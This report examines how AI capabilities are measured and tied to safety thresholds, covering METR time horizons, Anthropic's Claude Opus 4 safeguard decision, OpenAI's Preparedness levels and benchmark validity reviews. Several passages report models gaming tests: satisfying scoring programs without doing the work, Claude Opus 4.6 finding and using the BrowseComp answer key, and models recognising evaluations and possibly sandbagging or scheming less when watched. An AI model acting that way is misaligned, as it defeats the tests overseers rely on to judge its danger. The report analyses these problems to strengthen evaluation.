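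### Ranking models and measuring the distance between them

A score is ordered if a higher number means a more capable model. It is also evenly spaced if each extra point means the same increase in capability, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores are usually only ordered. They can show which of two models is better but not by how much, so they can't establish whether progress is speeding up.

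Suppose that three models released a year apart score 10%, 30% and 60% on a benchmark. Whether progress sped up or slowed down depends on the scale. In percentage points, the gains are 20 and then 30, so progress sped up. In log odds, the quantity on the left side of METR's formula, the gains are 1.35 and then 1.25, so progress slowed slightly. A statistician might prefer log odds because percentages get squeezed together near 0 and 100. But both scales rank the models identically, and nothing in the scores shows which scale is right.

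Hours are a familiar unit and make the scale easier to understand, but they do not avoid this problem, because equal steps in time need not be equal steps in capability. A horizon that goes from one hour to two, four and eight is growing steadily if measured in doublings but accelerating if measured in hours. METR counts doublings, which is the natural choice for growth this fast, but doing so does not show whether each doubling is equally hard to achieve.

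Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. By this measure, METR's scale is unevenly spaced, at least at the lower end.

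### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

To find this flat stretch, Nguyen and Fithian needed a measure of difficulty that didn't assume human time was the right one. They used item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are at the same time, from the pattern of who answered what. In its simplest form,

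ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty 1, 50% at difficulty 2 and 27% at difficulty 3. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every task by about 2.7, so the scale is evenly spaced in that sense.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty this way and then worked out how difficulty changes with the time a task takes humans. On all 12 measures they tried, their curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a version of METR's method did. Most of the gain came from models that are now old, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

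They also found that their ability scores, once rescaled, matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its labels in hours are inaccurate. This supports using the chart to follow trends more than it supports statements such as "this model can do a 15-minute task".

The points of ability are evenly spaced, but a point has no meaning outside the set of tasks that produced it. The simple formula also assumes that a single number can describe a model. If one model is better at mathematics and another at software, no single ranking of tasks by difficulty will fit both.

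The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks using similar methods. Models tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one link the two, so the index can continue after a benchmark is saturated. It covers much more than METR's tasks do, but Nguyen and Fithian note that its scores are harder to interpret because they are not tied to an outside quantity such as human time.

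In Lee's breakdown of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. The gaps are equal, but nobody can say what more a model could do if it scored two points higher. GPT-6 Astra also scored 170 on a mathematics version of the index and 164 on a software version, a six-point difference that is larger than its lead over either of the other models.

Anthropic's safety rules now depend on whether a scale like this is evenly spaced. Its July 2026 policy sets a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress", which a model meets when capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI's own contribution is plausibly the reason (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026),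 METR used the Epoch index as one of its measures when it estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though Anthropic had said only that it might do so imminently.

"Twice as fast" has no meaning on a scale that only ranks results. If a point on the index is easier to gain at 160 than at 140, some of the apparent acceleration comes from the scale. A point could equally be harder to gain at 160, in which case progress has accelerated by more than a factor of two. Comparing scales with different weaknesses would help, and so would direct evidence of how much faster research is going.

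### Whether human time predicts difficulty

In 2024, METR itself called human time "not a great metric" of how hard a task is for a model, but chose it for practical reasons. Testers can measure it fairly objectively and compare what a person and a model would cost for the same job. If models fail mainly because errors build up, or because long tasks are expensive to provide as training data, success should also fall as tasks get longer.

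Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts AI difficulty well across METR's whole collection of software tasks, despite the flat stretch. They also cite two cases where it did not. METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on tasks about understanding video, and another group found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of paid work. Where the link is that weak, the formula still produces a "horizon" for a model, but it doesn't help much in predicting which tasks the model can do. Before using a time horizon for laboratory biology, researchers would have to show that the tasks that take novices a long time are also the ones on which AI advice fails.

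### Tidy tasks and work that needs judgement

Most of METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic check, while most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no automatic measure of success. Yet people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes.

METR rejects that reading. It describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, since an experienced colleague already knows the project and would often be quicker. It also reports that agents did worse on messier tasks. But when it estimated horizons in other fields, it found similar exponential growth from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. This is a fair defence of the trend, but such large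 differences are also a reason to name the kind of task whenever a horizon is quoted.

The November update tested open-ended work directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations. METR staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR called newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

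Models are therefore improving at this kind of work too, but we can't calculate a doubling time from three or four verbal grades. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain hard to establish on tasks without an automatic check. This gap makes it harder to forecast automated AI research.

### Running out of long tasks

The January update raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest, mainly because timing people on long tasks is expensive. A single attempt at a 40-hour task takes a week of a professional's time, and several people have to try it for the average to be reliable.

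The estimates are least reliable for the current leading models. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By August it had published no horizon for some later models, including GPT-5.5. Modelling choices also affect the estimates, though less. METR calculated in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

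Cheating is another problem with long tasks. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, for instance because a model had satisfied the scoring program without doing the work. METR has people check suspicious runs and rescore them, so a new model's time horizon depends partly on how much cheating they catch.

METR has responded by building longer tasks, and its November update extends well beyond the old limit, but the new tasks also have estimated human times. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the roughly straight relationship between human time and difficulty may not continue for tasks longer than any yet tested. It could flatten again, in which case horizons would rise sharply while ability barely changed, or it could steepen, in which case horizons would stall while models kept improving.

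Few other groups could catch such an error. In Costa's audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those 52 results share tasks and methods, so they aren't 52 independent confirmations of the trend.

### From hours to danger

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the time-horizon chart does not measure how many jobs AI could replace or how likely an AI takeover is. The 2024 protocol set out a way to connect the score to decisions. A developer would choose how much risk to accept, work out the lowest score at which an agent could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and allow for possible gains from better elicitation or further training.

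METR did not think it could defend a full set of thresholds, and offered only one, which it deliberately set low. It considered a model with a horizon below one hour unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even if the developer then scaled it up fourfold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated horizon was about one hour and o3's was about two, so leading models passed that threshold in 2025. Because the threshold was low, passing it does not show that these models are dangerous. But METR's reassurance no longer covers them, and the protocol had no higher threshold to use instead.

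The time horizon does not measure some dangers, so a short horizon does not rule them out. METR gave the example of a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but poor at using a computer, and it also excluded models that make a pandemic more likely by advising people.

Even for autonomous agents, the right horizon depends on the threat. An agent that has to earn money, rent computers and avoid detection must do many routine tasks dependably. METR argued that an agent that succeeded at such tasks only 10% of the time would almost never complete dozens of them in a row. But an attacker who can try thousands of targets may need only a 10% success rate. On the curve fitted to GPT-5's 2025 results, the horizon is 25 minutes at 80% success, 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and about 34 hours at 10%. METR had few tasks that long, so the last figure is a rough extrapolation, but the spread is far larger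 than the difference between one model and the next. Before writing a number of hours into its safety rules, a company would have to decide what success rate would make the threat serious.

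## Pass-fail thresholds in company safety rules: the Claude Opus 4 decision

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide from a set of test scores whether to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Its own rules called for them unless it could show that the model was a long way from being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic could not show this, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards and said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

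### What the rules required

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, requires the company to add a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model passes a capability threshold. Under ASL-2, which covered all its models before Claude Opus 4, Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous requests and protected their weights against opportunistic thieves. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that ASL-3 adds programs that monitor users' requests and the model's answers and block weapons-related material in real time. It also adds more than 100 security controls, mainly against skilled non-state attackers.

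A model crosses the weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compares that help with what people could do with the tools available in 2023. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force let the company keep a model under ASL-2 only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, so an unclear result called for the stricter safeguards.

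### The tests and their cut-offs

Anthropic published its results in a system card, a long report that accompanies a model's release. The card also covers Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic tested at the same time.

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial on planning a weapon | 2.8 times or less is acceptable, 5 times or more is a significant risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
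| Virology task 1 for AI agents | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 for AI agents | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| LAB-Bench, four categories | Human level in all four | Reached in three | Close in three |

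The uplift trial addressed the threat most directly. Participants, in groups of 8 to 10, each had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the internet group, 42% for the Sonnet 4 group and 63% for the Opus 4 group. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. The trial was small, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that Anthropic was the only one of seven developers to have reported a human uplift trial.

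Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was on the acceptable side of the 2.8 cut-off, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the danger. The small size of the trial supports that judgement. Anthropic reported margins of plus or minus 13 points on the internet group's average of 25% and the Opus 4 group's 63%. If those margins are standard deviations among nine people per group, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are 95% margins of error, it runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include 2.8. The ratio would also have reached 2.8 if the internet group had averaged 22.5%.

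No model could have reached the upper cut-off, a ratio of 5. The internet group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone who had Claude would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was impossible too. If it means a score of 80%, participants could have reached it, but their ratio would have been only 3.2.

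In the virology tasks, the model worked alone as an agent, designing a workflow and laboratory protocols. On the first task, Opus 4's best score in five attempts was 83%, which passed the cut-off for ruling the danger in. In a test of creative biology, Opus 4 averaged 45% but scored 81% when the best of 30 answers to each question counted. Anthropic relied on the average in that test because an attacker could not tell which answer was correct. The same reasoning would favour using the lower average score in virology too, unless the attacker could check each attempt in a laboratory.

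### How mixed results became one decision

Anthropic had no formula for combining these results. Opus 4 scored above some cut-offs and below others, and on the second virology task it scored between two cut-offs. The tests also didn't deserve equal weight. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2, already beat the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test, so passing that test was not enough to show that Opus 4 needed a stricter standard. Anthropic considered the weapons questions unreliable because human graders had scored them.

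The company also relied on experts' opinions. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days, in an exercise that had no numerical cut-off. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but that both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but "it's close enough that we can't rule it out." Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

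Anthropic could be cautious because the safeguards were ready. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided to put them in place in anticipation of its next models, although Sonnet 3.7 had not needed them. If Claude Opus 4 didn't need them either, the main drawbacks were some extra computing and some blocked questions from legitimate scientists. Releasing the model without safeguards it did need could have helped someone build a weapon. It makes sense to act on weak evidence when one kind of error is so much more harmful than the other.

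The decision about Sonnet 4 is harder to defend. The model scored between the two cut-offs on both virology tasks, a range in which Anthropic's method required further evaluation. Anthropic kept it under ASL-2, noting that it scored below the cut-off for ruling the danger in. But the question under the policy was whether the model was far from the threshold, and a score below that cut-off does not show that it was. The ratio of 1.70 was better evidence, although it came from an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. Anthropic did not expect further testing to change the outcome.

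### Where the cut-offs came from

Some of the cut-offs came from comparisons with people, such as the experts' average score on the Virology Capabilities Test. These cut-offs are easy to explain, but the score at which a model matches experts on a written test isn't necessarily the score at which it could help a novice succeed in a laboratory.

Anthropic took the 2.8 and 5 in the uplift trial from what it called its threat analysis. The system card does not include the calculation, so outsiders can't check whether 2.8 is too high or too low. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker stand-in for real attacks, which also require materials, practical skill and persistence, but it used a similar cut-off to be conservative. It also said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

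David Duvenaud, who worked on evaluations with a team at Anthropic, described a similar problem in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024). The team could not defend any way of combining separate levels of hacking, planning and social engineering into one threshold. For tests of whether models could sabotage people's work, it instead simulated hundreds of thousands of interactions over a year of use and worked backward to the threshold.

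A threshold based on the risk a company accepts can be demanding. Suppose that a model will have 200,000 relevant conversations in a year, and the company accepts a 10% chance that at least one of them leads to a serious success. If the conversations are independent, the success rate per conversation has to be below about one in 1.9 million. No test with a few hundred questions can measure a rate that low, so the company would still need assumptions to get from the score to the threshold, but critics could see and dispute them.

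Few companies state how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. The scores cover only the written policies, not whether companies follow them. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own policies, but it is unclear what would count as violating a vague one.

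### Why ruling out is harder than ruling in

A model may fail a test only because the testers did not elicit its full ability. The result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, but deciding that the model is safe requires an upper bound.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one common type on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when allowed several. A company with a cut-off of 50% would have called the model safe after the first test because the testers' technique was poor.

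Anthropic has also had problems with elicitation. Anthropic (2026) lists several shortcomings from the first year of its policy, including tests that omitted basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. On the first virology task in the Opus 4 tests, the finished model scored higher than the version without safeguards that testers use to avoid refusals, so testing only the version without safeguards would have understated the danger.

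Barnett and Thiergart argue that more thorough testing cannot solve this within current methods, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. But they allow an exception in principle for misuse. To rule out misuse, testers need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do, rather than everything it can do. Testers can have advantages over an amateur, such as access to a model without safeguards and the ability to train it further. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them, and a hostile government may be better at elicitation than the testers.

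For a model that might act on its own, the relevant limit is what it can get itself to do. The model might also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Extra training on a dangerous task can reveal abilities that a model has been holding back, but people can supply this training only for tasks they know how to do themselves. Such training would do little to reveal, for example, an ability to find a new kind of software flaw.

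### Models that recognise a test

Deliberate underperformance requires a model to recognise that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several measurements of this evaluation awareness. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reported that the model said it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. In other research, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. It found signs that the model thought it was being tested in about 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations.

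The gap between 26% and less than 1% suggests that the tool was detecting something specific to tests. The gap between 9% and 26% is harder to interpret because the figures come from different tests and methods. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that models recognise tests much more often than they say they do. That is plausible, but a direct comparison would need both measurements on the same transcripts.

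These figures show how large the error could be if a model failed a dangerous-capability test on purpose, though none of them shows that a model did. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test where anything below 50% rules out the danger, and it recognises 26% of the tasks as tests. If it deliberately failed all of those and would otherwise have done as well on them as on the rest, its true score would be 0.40/0.74, or about 54%, which is above the cut-off. At a recognition rate of 9%, its true score would be about 44%, still below the cut-off. So a recognition rate that hardly matters for a model far below the cut-off can reverse the result for one that is close.

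Awareness of being tested affects measures of inclination more directly than measures of ability, since a model can behave well in a test without hiding any ability. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, below the safety limit of 10%. If recognising tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. Running more of the same test would not reveal this, so testers have to compare behaviour in settings that look like tests with behaviour in settings that look like ordinary use. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, demonstrated the effect by suppressing a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test, which increased its covert behaviour.

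A model that recognizes a test can also score higher because of it. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had inferred that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. The model had shown research skill, but its score no longer measured performance on the questions. Concluding that a model has a capability is therefore safer than concluding that it lacks one only if testers check how the model succeeded.

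### OpenAI's levels and Google DeepMind's early warnings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025) bars the release of a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one.

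A margin of this kind allows for progress between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in methods), so that its tests would give a warning while the model was still that far from the threshold. METR's time-horizon protocol made a similar allowance for fourfold scaling. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such buffers assume easier precursor abilities appear well before dangerous ones. The gap may be smaller than expected, or the two kinds of ability may appear together, for example after a single improvement in training or elicitation.

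In August 2026, OpenAI reached a decision much like Anthropic's. After a few days of internal tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it believed the model did meet the threshold.

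OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding. In February 2026, nine months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still described the evidence on biological risk as ambiguous. The difference is probably partly due to hacking tests taking days while laboratory trials take months.

But the hacking threshold also left room for judgement, despite its pass-fail form, because it depends on the word "hardened". A model can meet it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right if "hardened" covers a range of defences. In its September announcement, OpenAI used the term "well-protected" instead.

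### From fixed tests to broader arguments

Since 2023 Anthropic has moved away from naming decisive tests in advance. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes and the company's reasons for them.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced prespecified tests with a general case that a model is far from a threshold, and dropped the sixfold buffer | The best tests changed too often, and nobody could measure the buffer confidently |
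| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one | Thresholds do not fall naturally into levels |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many users was the larger threat |
| February 2026 | Separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry | One company can't keep overall risk low alone |
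| July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research again | The threshold had been hard to define in measurable terms |

In explaining the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. The laboratory trial it had supported did not resolve the question either. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case to outsiders.

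Its threshold for automated AI research caused similar trouble. Earlier that month the company had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said that this decision required more subjective judgements than it would like. To supplement those judgements, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. It now publishes risk reports every three to six months, covering capabilities, threats and safeguards together. In version 3.4, Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

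OpenAI has kept its levels but relies less on any single result. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes frequent automated tests and occasional "deep dives" by experts to check that the automated tests measure the right things. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch notes that the company treats any one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*, reports that by December 2025 OpenAI was assuming new models could pose a High risk.

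After an OpenAI test reached Hugging Face's systems and Astra neared the Critical level, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored. Safety rules based on a test just before release can't prevent harm a model causes during training or the test itself.

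### The case for a line and the case against

A continuous score has no built-in point at which a company must act, so a company under commercial pressure can always decide that a small increase in capability doesn't matter. Anthropic's creative biology test had no clear cut-off, and the company took a score similar to Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence of safety. Anthropic warned in its system card that with this approach, gradual changes could cross an important threshold unnoticed. If every new model could score 10% higher than the last without causing concern, the score could nearly double in seven releases.

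A threshold agreed in advance makes that kind of drift visible, and some evidence suggests it changes behaviour. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop the classifiers it used with Opus 4, because staff knew a model might soon need them for release. Outsiders can also hold a company to a threshold, but not to a promise to consider all the evidence.

Opponents of fixed cut-offs can point to the same case. A trial with 8 to 10 people per group was too small to distinguish 2.5 from 3, so the figure of 2.8 is less exact than it looks. A pass-or-fail result alone would also have hidden how close Opus 4 was to the threshold, which was the reason for the decision. Companies can also redefine thresholds as models approach them. The May 2025 change to the security standard came about a week before the release of Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post published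 on the day of the release, accused the company of changing one of its 2023 commitments. The timing is a good reason for suspicion but doesn't prove bad faith, since companies learn most about a rule when they first have to apply it.

Commentators also disagreed about the larger rewrite in 2026. Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on in making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky replied to such objections in advance in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, judged it better for a company to admit constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. As a partial remedy, Stelling and colleagues suggest logging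 every change with its justification, as Anthropic does, so that outsiders can tell adaptation from weakening.

### Combining a scale, a margin and a cut-off

A company can use both a continuous score and a pass-fail threshold. It can report the score, estimate how far the true danger might exceed it, and commit to act when the score plus that margin reaches the danger level. The margin has to cover measurement error, weak elicitation and progress before the next test.

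Suppose a company decides that agents able to complete 16-hour tasks would be dangerous. A model's measured time horizon might be too low by a factor of 1.5 because of measurement error, and better elicitation might raise it by a factor of 2. If time horizons double every four months and the next test is six months away, they will grow by a factor of about 2.8 before then. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 8.5, so the company should act when a model's measured horizon reaches 16/8.5, or about 1.9 hours.

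If the measurement turned out to be accurate and elicitation complete, the company would have acted about a year before it needed to. Acting that early is reasonable if the precaution is filtering dangerous biology questions, but a year without training new models would be a very large sacrifice. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had been able to implement ASL-3 alone but might not be able to meet stricter requirements without collective action. A company could therefore set several thresholds, with light precautions far below the danger level and more burdensome ones closer to it.

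Anthropic's virology tasks already had part of this design, since scores between 50% and 80% called for more evaluation. But there was no rule for what to do if the evidence was still unclear after that. Applying stricter safeguards by default until the company had ruled out the danger would have matched its treatment of Opus 4 and required it to justify exempting Sonnet 4.

The measure itself still has to track the danger. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has suggested that companies use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to decide when a model has reached a shared threshold. Perplexity is continuous and easy to measure, but a company would need separate evidence to know what level corresponds to the ability to help with a weapon or break into a hardened network. The proposal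 does not specify the exact cut-off.

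## Expert reviews and statistical checks of validity

A company that ties its safeguards to a test score needs evidence that the score tracks the danger. Some comes from experts who read how the test works and judge whether it supports the conclusions people draw from it. Researchers can also use statistics to measure how scores on the test relate to scores on other tests and to events outside the test.

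Batalis compares expert review to a journal club, where scientists discuss what the researchers in a published paper measured and what claims that measurement supports. In one example, a paper reports that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it than untreated ones. But the treated cells might be making as much as before and breaking it down faster. A careful reader can notice this gap without new data, and can check AI tests in the same way.

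### What 29 reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed list of questions about what each benchmark measured, where its tasks came from, how its makers scored it and what they claimed.

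| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Used only a convenience sample of tasks | 12.3% |
| Used a convenience sample for some tasks | 27.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Compared results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

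Definitions were given for 78.2% of the benchmarks, but nearly half of these were contested because they concerned things that people define in many different ways, such as harmlessness. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition (0.782 × 0.522).

A convenience sample is a set of tasks that test makers use because it is easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can handle larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

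The lack of uncertainty estimates may be the most serious problem for a company that uses a cut-off, as the wide margins of error around Claude Opus 4's uplift ratio showed.

A second reviewer also read a random sample of 46 papers, and the reviewers' agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That would mean giving the same answer to a yes-or-no question about 76% of the time. The broad pattern is too strong for such disagreements to explain, but a difference of a few percentage points means little.

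The 53.4% of papers that gave evidence of validity include some whose evidence was poor. Bean and colleagues searched only conference papers, so they left out tests that companies published without peer review, including many dangerous-capability evaluations.

### Eight recommendations and what they can't settle

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. Most apply directly to problems that have come up in dangerous-capability testing.

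| Recommendation | What it involves | A relevant case |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State what the test covers and leaves out, and measure its parts separately | Research groups meant different things by self-replication |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Check whether format or unrelated skills affect scores | Some models copied a stray dollar sign into their virology answers |
| Build a representative set of tasks | Sample from everything the construct includes | SCONE-bench's main set held only contracts that thieves had already robbed |
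| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Compare results on the old and new versions | METR's new tasks stretched its time-horizon scale |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some tasks secret and check whether models have seen the rest | GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on older software flaws and 39% on recent ones |
| Use statistics to compare models | Justify the sample size and report uncertainty | Two versions of Claude Mythos finished a hacking range in 3 and 6 of 10 attempts |
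| Analyse errors | Find out why models fail | Notebooks showed that many novices had chosen the wrong pieces of DNA |
| Justify construct validity | Explain each step from the definition to the claim | Anthropic did not publish the calculation behind its 2.8 cut-off |

Bean and colleagues tried the checklist on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. Its makers had defined what they were measuring, written new questions and reported variation between runs, but they had not analysed errors. Models also later did much worse on new questions of the same kind, which probably means the originals had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues concluded that GSM8K was generally a valid test of school mathematics, but that people who used it as a test of logical reasoning needed to explain the connection.

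They don't expect every benchmark to meet every item, and they suggest that benchmark makers publish the completed checklist and explain any items they skipped. That would help readers find a test's weak points, but the number of items met doesn't measure validity. A written biology exam could meet the first seven items and still lack the link to laboratory work, which matters more than all seven.

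### Safety benchmarks and the risks they miss

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It defined safety broadly, so the sample includes tests for biased or abusive text and for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) tested only for risks that researchers already understood, using triggers they had fixed in advance. Another 33 searched for new forms of familiar risks. Five dealt with known technical problems that people don't usually treat as safety issues, such as models doing worse on unfamiliar data. Only two could reveal risks that nobody had foreseen.

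That imbalance is partly unavoidable, since a fixed test can only score behaviour chosen in advance, and there are good reasons to start dangerous-capability evaluations from a threat model. But scores don't reveal behaviour that nobody thought to score. The AI Security Institute learned that its agents were acting against outsiders when its security team noticed unusual network traffic; the agents' results on the hacking task hadn't shown it. An easier improvement would be for test makers to list the risks they haven't covered, which only 72 of the 210 had done.

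Yu and colleagues also objected to how the benchmarks expressed risk. In engineering, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Yet 166 of the benchmarks (79%) relied mainly or entirely on the share of cases in which a model passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

A failure rate also depends on which prompts the testers chose, so it is not the probability of harm in use. Suppose a model handles a million conversations a day and gives a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous requests. It will give about 20 harmful answers a day if one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request, and about two if one in 10,000 does. When Yu and colleagues accounted for how common the requests were, they found that systems with similar benchmark scores could differ about tenfold in risk.

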